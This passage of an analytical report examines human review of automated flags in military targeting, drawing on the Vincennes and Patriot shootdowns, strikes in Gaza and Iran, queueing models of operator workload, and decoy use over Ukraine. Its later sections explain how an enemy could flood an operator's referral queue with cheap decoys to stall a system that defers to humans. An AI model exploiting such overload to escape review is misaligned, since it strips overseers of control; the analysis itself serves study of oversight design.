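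The first mistake came soon after take-off, when a sailor queried the aircraft's transponder and got a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had left the equipment set to the range of the airport, which also served military aircraft, so the code probably came from a plane on the ground. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that another sailor checked the airline timetable and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the airliner was late.

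A petty officer then reported over the command circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. Two medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a stressed person rejects data that conflict with what he expects. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him, and later said he "had no reason to doubt" the men who reported to him.

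Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes, while his ship was also fighting small boats, and he had less than one minute to make the final decision. He had already declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because it was emitting no military radar signals. While he waited, he received a false report instead of better evidence.

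The reviewing commanders disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General Crist of Central Command thought the last report may have been pivotal, while Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive. Both were judging their own side's forces and defended the captain.

The extra people added little checking, which is worrying for anyone designing a referral process. Three other crew members supported the claim of a descent, but the inquiry couldn't establish that they had reached it independently. A second reviewer who hears the first one's conclusion may just repeat it.

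Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, stating that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The inquiry's findings contradict this account, because the crew misread accurate data and had no correct identification from Aegis to reject. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately and picked up a transponder code of the kind airliners use, but Iranian military aircraft also used such codes, and Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft.

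### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews in the 2003 Iraq war made the opposite mistake and accepted wrong classifications. The British inquiry into the lost Tornado, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the aircraft's transponder had probably lost power without the airmen knowing. As the Tornado descended towards its base, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

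The crew had about one minute. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

They also had little information that the computer lacked. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. According to the inquiry, seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

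Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that war. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two hit friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crew training didn't cover this. The general who commissioned Hawley's study complained of "absolute trust in automation". Hawley puts much of the blame on the people who designed the system, wrote its procedures and assigned inexperienced soldiers to key posts.

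The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack far better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator oversight and control.

Giving operators more control would address the Patriot failures, but the crew of the Vincennes had plenty of control and still made the wrong decision. Neither system raised an anomaly flag, so both cases are only indirect evidence of how well operators judge referrals. A warning that the "missile" matched nothing in Iraq's arsenal would have given the Patriot crew a reason to hesitate, but they would still have had only a minute to decide, and their training discouraged hesitation.

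### Review times in Gaza and Iran

The best-known figure for review times comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted an Israeli intelligence officer who had spent about 20 seconds on each person that Lavender, a target-recommendation system, had marked as a militant. The Israeli military replied that its systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and argue that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without logs of when analysts opened and approved each case.

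The public figures on the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 concern the pace of strikes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven. A thousand strikes a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time spent reviewing each target can be longer, because many teams work in parallel and can prepare targets long beforehand. If 50 teams had shared the work and started from nothing that morning, they could have spent 72 minutes on each target.

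Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed but people may be unable to keep up. Critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The US military has confirmed using AI tools to sift data "in seconds", according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), but this describes only the software's speed, not how long people took to decide.

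On the first day of the war, a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Just Security reports that a preliminary US inquiry found American forces probably responsible and attributed the error to outdated target data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes something close to a failed referral. It cites three sources who told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

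People later in the chain may have had no warning. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that recent satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had outdated information and no comparison of old and new pictures had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The two accounts are compatible, since a reviewer can't act on an alert that somebody has already dismissed.

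An unreleased Pentagon review also blamed staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a later Bloomberg report described in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). In March, Central Command had declined to comment on AI's role while the investigation continued, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. When Bloomberg asked about flaws in the target database, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains it, pointed to its analysts' thorough work, according to The Decoder. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reports that by September Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to verify intelligence, although the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

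### Whether people see through deception

People have an advantage over software when a trick is designed to fool the software. A rectangle of odd colours on a car roof or a zebra-striped lorry looks strange to a person, who can usually still see the vehicle if the picture is good enough.

Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly. Human analysts identified 84% correctly, which means they got about one in six wrong. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The article gives no human figure for those conditions, so the size of the analysts' advantage there is unclear.

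In classic tests from the 1950s, the US Army researcher John Johnson measured how much detail observers needed when viewing scale models of vehicles through night-vision equipment. To succeed half the time, they had to resolve about one pair of lines across the target's narrower side to detect it, four to recognise it as a tank, and just over six to identify the model of tank. A pair of lines takes at least two pixels, so recognition needs about eight pixels and identification about 13. An operator who receives an image in which a vehicle is four pixels wide may detect it but will usually be unable to recognise it.

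Johnson's models were not designed to deceive anyone, and few studies appear to have tested how well people judge infrared or low-resolution military images that contain adversarial patches. A printed pattern may barely show in a thermal image because it can be at the same temperature as the paint around it. The operator would then lose the visual clue, but a patch designed for colour cameras would probably also lose its effect on software that uses the thermal image.

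Good decoys are harder to identify because they also imitate what people look for. An operator who has only a Gerbera's radar echo has no odd pattern to notice. To do better than the software, the operator needs evidence from outside the radar, such as a camera view or a report of where the drone was launched.

### What helps

One simple remedy is to hide the software's answer. In a 2022 study, Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked people to judge wildlife photographs, including some that an AI system had deferred to humans. People judged these most accurately when they knew the system had deferred but didn't see its prediction.

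A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose there are two classes, an operator alone is right 84% of the time, and the software is right on 60% of the cases it refers, with independent errors. If the operator sees the software's answer and adopts it in a fifth of disagreements, accuracy falls to 79%. If the software were right 95% of the time, deferring as often would raise accuracy to 86%. But the software refers cases because its answers are doubtful, so they are least useful when the operator needs help. Where time allows, the operator can answer first and see the prediction afterwards, as in the aircraft experiments.

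An explanation of the flag is more useful if it gives the operator something to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs encourage people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. The heatmap in the whaler example gave the officer something to check by leading him to the harpoon, whereas "Anomaly score 0.93" would not have shown him where to look.

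The display also has to make the decisive facts easy to find. The main screens on the Vincennes couldn't show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended studying a simple label for "ascending" or "descending". Similarly, a referral about an image should show the original picture, with its date, next to an older one of the same place. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag conflicts for human review. This check might have revealed the school in Minab, but it would also have added another alert that hurried officials could dismiss.

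Training can prepare operators for the cases that software gets wrong. Army investigators criticized Patriot training for "rote drills", and Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's advice to use confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Such exercises let crews practise disagreeing with the software without risking lives.

Test cases can also be inserted into live work, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. This helps counter people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Adding five manipulated test images an hour to each operator's flags from the drone fleet would raise the share that deserve action from 4.5% to about 20%. It would also give each operator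 40 scored cases in an eight-hour shift, which could supply the performance records that deferral rules need.

The tests take time away from real flags, and operators may start to assume that anything strange is a test. The system therefore has to reveal each test as soon as the operator has answered, and keep it away from any weapon system.

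## Referral queues when one operator supervises many platforms

An operator's correct judgment of a flag doesn't help if it comes too late. The hypothetical fleet of 40 drones sends about 25 flags an hour, nearly all of them false. If each takes two minutes to review, one operator could get through them all in 50 minutes of each hour, but most flags would wait several minutes before the operator looked at them.

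### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of platforms that one person can handle at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Interaction effort, IE, is roughly the time a person needs to get it going again. Then

fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE

Each drone in the fleet raises a flag about every 96 minutes. If each review takes two minutes, the neglect time (NT) is 94 minutes and the fan-out is 96/2, or 48 drones. By this measure, an operator with 40 drones has spare capacity.

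Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can raise NT just by making a robot slower, which may not help the mission. Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing.

The formula leaves out waiting. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so a second vehicle that needs help has to queue, and a third may need help without anyone noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added a waiting time, WT, to the interaction time, IT:

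fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In one experiment, 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, using one of four planning aids. Waits averaged 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Including all the waits cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one operator can supervise, by 36–67%, depending on the aid.

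The 36% cut came with the most automated aid, which armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. A less automated aid highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but its users became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough.

### How long a flag waits

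The simplest queue model, called M/M/1, has one operator who takes cases in order. Cases arrive independently at random, and review times also vary randomly. If τ is the average review time and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, the average wait before review is

τ × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The fleet's operator is busy 84% of the time, so a flag waits about 10 minutes on average. A lorry at 40 km/h covers nearly 7 km in that time. About one flag in six gets immediate attention, and about one in six waits more than 20 minutes.

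Referrals can wait even though the operator has free time, because they arrive at random, sometimes close together, and the operator can't use earlier idle time to handle them. A busier operator has less free time to clear each backlog, so the next cluster is more likely to arrive before the last one is cleared. The table shows the effect of different numbers of drones.

| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait |
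|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 33 | 69% | 4.5 minutes |
| 40 | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 45 | 94% | 32 minutes |
| 48 | just over 100% | grows without limit |

With the original fan-out of 48 drones, the operator thus never catches up. With 24 drones, the average wait is two minutes, and the corrected formula gives a fan-out of 94/(2 + 2) + 1, which is also about 24. Queueing alone therefore halves the fan-out, before allowing for flags that the operator fails to notice.

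Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends a similar limit of 60–70% for repair robots, which don't get tired, because a system near full load can't absorb bursts of work or breakdowns. With a 70% limit, the fleet's operator could supervise about 33 drones.

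### Long cases and bursts

Some flags take much longer to review than others. To account for this, *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard formula that multiplies the M/M/1 wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their average. If every review took exactly two minutes, c would be 0 and the wait would halve to about 5 minutes. If nine reviews in ten took one minute and the tenth took 11, the average would still be two minutes, but the wait would rise to about 17 minutes.

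Bursts make waits longer still, and M/M/1 leaves them out because it treats each flag as independent. The drones carry the same detector, so a snow shower or a friendly convoy with new markings can set off many of them together. Suppose 50 flags arrive in an hour. The operator reviews 30, and the last flag waits about 40 minutes. If flags then return to the usual 25 an hour, the operator can clear only about five of the leftover cases each hour, so the backlog lasts for about four hours. (An enemy could cause such an hour on purpose.)

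An operator's average workload doesn't show the risk of simultaneous alerts or long waits. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person helping ten robots as they learn manual tasks would be busy 8.5–31% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that these averages put no limit on either.

Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that busier operators took longer to turn their attention to a waiting vehicle. Their simulation matched real data better when it included this delay, which suggests that the waits in the table are too short at high loads.

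Operators could shorten a long queue by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that when work piles up, a reviewer who wants to limit the total loss should examine fewer items and spend less time on each. This shortens the queue but makes review least careful when the workload is highest. Their model concerns office work such as checking AI-written code, and they didn't observe reviewers working this way. Still, a commander can't assume from a short queue that operators are reviewing flags properly.

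### One commander and 100 vehicles

Some field results seem to contradict these small numbers. In OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, a single "swarm commander" directed ground robots and small drones through mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and conclude that a single human can.

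The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Body sensors measured heart rate, breathing and other signs of effort, and software used these readings to estimate workload every five seconds. Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3%) were above the overload threshold. Workload crossed the threshold in eight of the 12 recorded shifts. The longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, during network failures when the commander was struggling to issue any orders.

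The evidence supports a more limited claim than the headline. The only two commanders had both helped develop the system. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the computer that passed on orders. On one of the most demanding shifts, the commander sent out 103 vehicles, but up to 30 of these were simulated. The shift with the most physical vehicles, 140, had two commanders. The headset also left no room for an eye tracker, so the team took its figures for visual workload from a model of a different task.

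Even so, the exercise showed that one trained person can direct a very large group. The commander chooses a "play", much as a quarterback does in American football, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. If the play is to survey a building, for example, the software picks the vehicles, which then plan their own routes. One such play was meant to send out nearly 60 vehicles.

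Judging suspicious images doesn't scale this way, because each one must be examined separately. At two minutes each, 60 flags from 60 drones take two hours. The number of plays depends on the commander's plan, but the number of flags depends on how many objects the drones see. A busy commander can also postpone the next play, but can't choose when a flag arrives or how long the object stays in view.

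OFFSET barely tested image recognition, because enemies, civilians and bombs were represented by AprilTags, printed codes that the vehicles' cameras could easily read. Adams and colleagues note that a system that made real recognition errors or displayed its confidence might increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact.

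The commanders' accounts support the distinction between directing a group and dealing with individuals. Both said that selecting individual vehicles by hand raised their workload. One felt "red lined" when he had to do it continually because he couldn't trust the automatic selection.

*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes today's swarms as one operator with many platforms. It cites a 2007 study that expected a limit of five vehicles per operator and says that 100 are now possible, but adds that armies have not used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

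### Alerts and changing numbers

If unnoticed problems cause most of the waiting, clear alerts should help. Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (*Show Me What's Wrong*, 2024) asked students to watch three or six simulated robots on a map. Every five seconds a robot began to stray from its path, and six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped. In half the trials, a warning icon appeared beside the robot's name.

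With six robots, the 21 participants included in the analysis corrected a stray robot about two seconds faster with icons than without. The median number of robots that stopped was two without icons and none with them. With three robots, the icons saved about one second. However, the icons marked robots that had actually strayed, and the remedy was always the same. The experiment supports making flags easy to see, but it doesn't show how well people handle flags when most are false and each needs a judgement.

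A warning also has to leave the supervisor time to act. Bahodi and colleagues describe how Breslow and others adapted the fan-out model to predict when a supervisor was about to let a vehicle come to harm. The model could then alert the supervisor beforehand. A referral system could similarly show how long each object is likely to stay within reach.

NASA's experience with civil aircraft suggests a much lower limit than OFFSET's. According to Aerospace America, NASA researchers at the Langley centre flew five drones at once with one supervisor for each, then simulated one person monitoring several. Operators said they could handle only one problem at a time and would need more automation for routine work. After seeing still pictures of a display with ten aircraft, they expected their attention to suffer. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten would "fundamentally change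 the task" and probably require a new display.

These were mainly opinions about a mock-up, so they don't establish that four is the limit. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number depends on what the operator has to do. This would explain much of the gap between NASA's four aircraft and OFFSET's 100 vehicles.

The number of platforms may also change during a shift, as drones crash or a colleague hands over a fleet. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

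When the number of drones rose by two or four from one clip to the next, people tended to report the same workload or less than when the number had been at the new level all along. After a small drop, they tended to report the same or more, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. Changes of eight or more removed these differences, but accuracy fell after a large increase and improved after a large decrease. A unit could therefore hand over drones a few at a time. Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring, and that tasking drones and handling new problems, which they didn't test, would take more of a real operator's time.

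### Ways to manage the queue

The table estimates how five remedies would change the fleet's average wait if everything went well. Review takes two minutes unless stated otherwise.

| Remedy | Assumption | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10 minutes |
| Triage | software correctly marks the most urgent fifth of flags | 2 minutes for these, 12 for the rest |
| Grouping | half the flags form groups of five, each as quick to judge as one flag | 2 minutes |
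| Pooling | four operators share the flags from four such fleets | 2 minutes |
| Pre-screening | a second check removes 60% of false flags and no true ones | 1 minute |
| Expiry | flags lapse after five minutes | 1.5 minutes, but 17% lapse unseen |

Triage changes the order of the cases without reducing the work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that if all questions take equally long, a single human should answer the most important one first. This follows from Smith's rule from 1956, which puts first the job with the highest loss per minute of delay divided by the time the job takes. Suppose one flag incurs a loss of 6 a minute until its review ends and takes three minutes to review, while another incurs 3 a minute and takes one minute. Reviewing the quicker one first gives a total loss of 27, compared with 30 in the other order.

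The rule assumes that losses build up steadily while a referral waits. Often a referral instead has a deadline, such as the moment a vehicle reaches a wood, after which reviewing it achieves nothing. The system should then skip cases the operator can't review in time. The greater weakness is that the software has to estimate the stakes for an object it has just failed to recognise. If it ranks a disguised missile launcher as a harmless lorry, triage delays the operator's review of the launcher.

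**Grouping** suits flags with a common cause. If ten lorries in a convoy carry the same new net, the operator can judge them together. But one mistake then applies to all ten, and a manipulated vehicle that resembles its neighbours is cleared with them. Waiting for a group to form also delays review of the first flag.

Pooling operators reduces waiting because an operator with an empty queue can take a flag from a busy colleague. Each of the four pooled operators is as busy as before, but a flag waits only when all four are occupied. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* gives the standard formula, Erlang C, for the probability of this.

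The advantage is easily lost because an operator who hasn't been following a drone needs time to understand its surroundings. If this adds just 20 seconds to each review, the four operators are busy nearly 98% of the time and the average wait rises from 2 minutes to about 24 minutes. Coordination also takes effort. When the two OFFSET commanders shared a swarm, one felt his workload fell, while the other felt it rose and cited the extra talking. Assigning a second operator to the original fleet is safer but more expensive. It would cut the average wait to about 25 seconds, but both operators would be idle more than half the time.

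**Pre-screening** by another model tends to remove the easy cases. In the table's example, about 10.7 flags an hour remain, 9.6 false and 1.1 true. If these take four minutes each instead of two, the operator is busy 72% of the time and the wait goes back up to 10 minutes, even with fewer than half as many flags. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI help can rescue an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the work and reduces total human time, including time spent repairing errors that slip through. The second model may also dismiss a true flag, so that no operator sees it.

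**Expiry rules** stop old cases from delaying new ones, but the system's default action then decides every case that expires. With a 30-second limit, as in the veto that Cummings and Mitchell tested, about 40% of the fleet's flags would expire before an operator saw them. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, requires the system to refuse an action if no operator can respond while the action can still be undone. Refusal suits the drone that may be about to strike a civilian lorry, but for the air-defence battery in the earlier example, refusing to fire is the worse default once the probability of a missile is above about 17%.

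*SARC* also argues that designers must consider how many people are available to answer when they set the rule for when the system asks a person. A unit that can't add staff could make its detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more manipulated objects. Automatic expiry hides the same trade-off because the system still appears to consult a person about every flag.

### Lost and jammed links

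None of these remedies helps a drone that can't reach an operator. Terrain and buildings can block a radio link, and an enemy can jam it. The OFFSET vehicles lost contact whenever they went indoors, and the network repeatedly failed outdoors. At one point the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute old, and a commander described giving orders then as "flying blind". A drone moving at 10 metres a second travels 300 metres in half a minute, so a slow link can make an operator's answer wrong as well as late.

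A drone that can't reach its operator can move until the link works. RUSI notes that it isn't technically hard to make drones change route or return to the operator when they encounter electronic warfare. But the drone may then lose sight of the object it flagged. In *FlyKites* (2025), a system for exploring places such as caves, robots pass data to one another and return to the operator at intervals. When one needs help, others form a chain to relay its signal. *MoRoCo* (2025) extends the idea to several operators and limits how out of date each operator's map can become. However, the robots in the relay stop exploring, and a strong jammer could break the chain.

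A low-bandwidth link may still carry a small cropped image of the suspicious object and a short reply. But the crop leaves out the surroundings, which the operator often needs to judge the case.

Otherwise the drone has to use its fallback. In the earlier strike example, a drone with no operator to ask should hold fire unless the probability of a real target is above 95%. A surveillance drone can store the image and carry on, but storing every flag creates a backlog when contact returns. After an hour without contact, the fleet sends about 25 old flags at once, while new ones keep arriving at 25 an hour. The operator has time for fewer than five extra reviews an hour, so clearing the backlog takes about five hours unless the system discards the flags that are too old to act on.

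## Using decoys to paralyse cautious weapons and sensors

Ordinary flags already keep the operator of the hypothetical 40-drone fleet busy 84% of the time. An enemy could deliberately fill the remaining time with decoys, perhaps as simple as heaps of branches under tarpaulins.

Decoys usually work because the enemy mistakes them for what they imitate. A dummy tank draws a missile, and Russia's Gerbera drones draw interceptors meant for armed Shaheds.

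A decoy can also work by creating doubt about what it is. It then draws attention instead of fire, or makes a cautious weapon hold back until a person has looked at it. Such a decoy only has to look unlike anything in the training data and be hard to dismiss at a glance, so it doesn't need to resemble a tank.

A decoy's effect depends partly on the defender's rules. A crude decoy wastes a missile if the battery fires at every doubtful echo, or time if the battery waits for an operator.

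### The paralysis argument

If a system holds back whenever it is unsure, an enemy may be able to stop it by keeping it unsure. For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The enemy can cause flags cheaply.
2. Each flag stops an action or uses scarce attention.
3. What the system does while it waits suits the enemy.
4. Nobody can quickly separate the forced flags from the rest.

An enemy can probably cause flags cheaply. Russia's Parodiya decoys are rudimentary wooden aircraft, according to Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses*, and they have to pass for Shaheds. An object that only has to look odd can be even cheaper. In the civilian tests described earlier, though, novelty detectors caught only 42% to 71% of unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At those rates, an enemy would need about six to ten objects to cause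 four flags, and wouldn't learn which of them had worked.

Whether the third condition holds depends on the mission. When a strike drone holds fire, the crew of a real launcher can use the delay to drive it into a wood. A surveillance drone can store the picture and fly on, so a flag alone needn't interrupt it. If an air-defence battery is set to fire at the last moment when no operator has answered, a decoy can make it waste an interceptor, but the enemy's missiles won't pass unopposed.

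Crude decoys seem weakest during sorting, because a person can often recognise a heap of branches in seconds. The enemy can respond by covering a real launcher with the same tarpaulin and branches, which is easier than making a heap look like a launcher. Once one heap in 20 might hide a launcher, the operator can't safely dismiss any of them at a glance.

### A few extra flags an hour

The fleet raises about 25 flags an hour, and the operator can review 30 at two minutes each, which leaves time for about five more. The table uses the same simple queue model as before, but adds decoys that the detector flags and the operator has to review like any other case.

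| Extra flagged decoys an hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 87% | 13 minutes |
| 2 | 90% | 19 minutes |
| 3 | 94% | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 97% | 66 minutes |
| 5 | just over 100% | grows without limit |

Four decoys add only eight minutes of work an hour, but they cut the operator's free time from about ten minutes an hour to less than two.

The 66-minute wait is a long-run average that the queue would take days to reach. If the decoys began at the start of an eight-hour shift, the average wait would be roughly half an hour by the end. With five decoys an hour, the queue would also grow slowly at first. With ten, about 40 more cases would be waiting after eight hours, which is 80 minutes of work.

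During such an attack, the share of the detector's flags that are correct would rise from 4.5% to about 18%, because the four decoys really are manipulated objects. A commander who watched only that figure would think the system was improving.

The attack works with so few decoys because the operator has little time to spare. With a second operator, the average wait would be about 37 seconds even with the four decoys, and the enemy would need about 35 decoys an hour to overload them both. Rejecting decoys quickly helps almost as much. If a single operator could reject each one in ten seconds, the enemy would need nearly 60 an hour to overload that operator.

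On the other hand, one heap can produce several flags if several drones fly over it. The software can prevent this by remembering places an operator has already checked, but the enemy could then move a launcher under a tarpaulin the operator has cleared.

### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia developed its plan for mixing decoys with armed drones in late 2022 and called it Operation False Target, according to Ukrinform's *AP: Russians start using thermobaric drones alongside decoys*. By 2024, unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine.

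The share has since been somewhat lower. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the remaining 40% were decoys. The Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman gave the same split in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. In April 2026, decoys were 35% of 6,583 long-range drones, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

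These decoys mainly draw fire. If defenders stopped nine in ten of April's decoys, they spent effort on more than 2,000 drones meant to be harmless. Every decoy they shot down also raised the published interception rate.

British officials told The Washington Times (2024) that Russia meant its decoys to confuse the radar picture and create more work for air-defence teams, in the hope of tiring them over time. The paralysis argument predicts this kind of effect, but the officials described Russia's aim and gave no measure of fatigue.

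A third use of decoys is to locate the defender's radars, and this doesn't depend on whether the defender believes the decoy. According to Militarnyi's *OSINT: Russia Increases Intensity of Drone Launches Over Ukraine* (2026), some of the drones carry reconnaissance equipment or transponders and help locate Ukrainian radars. A crew that switches on its radar to check whether a drone is a decoy may therefore reveal its position.

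The interception figures are evidence against paralysis. On each of four nights in February 2026, Russia launched about 400 drones, and the interception rate never fell below 89%, according to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026). That rate includes decoys, so the rate for armed drones could have been lower. If 40% of the drones were decoys and every drone that got through was armed, the defenders would still have stopped about 82% of the armed ones.

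In some of the largest attacks of June and July 2025, only about 3% of drones hit anything, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The rate rose in August, possibly because Russia chose targets closer to the front, so it would be wrong to blame the earlier low rate on the size of the waves. But there is no sign in these figures that adding drones made the defenders freeze.

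In 2026, the speed of Russian drones seems to have caused Ukraine's air defences more trouble than doubt about which drones were decoys. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, found that the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen in June, after Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in May. Russia used about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, reports that the interception rate fell from 90.1% to 86.8% from June to July, although Russia launched 15% fewer drones. Welsch attributes the fall mainly to faster models.

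Defenders also cannot safely learn to recognise decoys and let them pass, because a drone correctly identified as a decoy model, such as the Gerbera, may be armed. British officials said in 2024 that some decoys carried up to 5 kilograms of explosives. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Ukrainian military intelligence had examined an enlarged Gerbera with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres.

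In the earlier air-defence example, a battery with no operator to ask should fire once the chance of a real missile is above about 17%. If an armed decoy did as much harm as that missile, arming one decoy in five would justify firing at all of them. A 25-kilogram warhead probably does less harm, so the share of armed decoys would have to be higher. Arming a few decoys keeps the others useful for drawing fire, but it also gives the defender a good reason not to hesitate.

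### Dummy launchers and tanks

Ground decoys, too, have mostly worked because the enemy mistook them for real targets. In August 2022, The Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles in Ukraine within a few weeks.

In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, the Pentagon said it had struck more than 11,000 targets in five weeks. i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* cites American intelligence assessments and says many of the targeted sites are believed to have held dummy installations. If so, the attackers did not doubt the decoys enough before striking them.

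According to The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours* (2026), the decoys made it hard for the United States to tell, after its strikes, how many real weapons it had destroyed. That uncertainty may lead a commander to strike the same place again or send aircraft to inspect it. This uses up attention, but the decoys did not cause paralysis, because the strikes continued.

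US intelligence later estimated that Iran still had about 75% of its pre-war mobile launchers, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. Decoys can explain at most part of this, since Iran also kept launchers underground and could reportedly restore some within hours of a strike.

NATO had a similar experience in Kosovo in 1999. According to Just Security, its pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, but a ground team later confirmed 93 hits and only 26 tanks completely destroyed. Serbian decoys contributed to the overcount, as did movement at night and the difficulty of judging damage from high altitude.

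The United States uses decoys as well. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage from September 2026 as the clearest evidence yet of American air-launched decoys around Iran. Such a decoy could help the attacker whether or not it fools a radar crew. A crew that takes it for a real aircraft and switches on the radar gives away its position, while a crew that suspects a decoy and leaves the radar off may miss real aircraft. The wreckage does not show how Iran's crews reacted.

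### Systems stalled by their own caution

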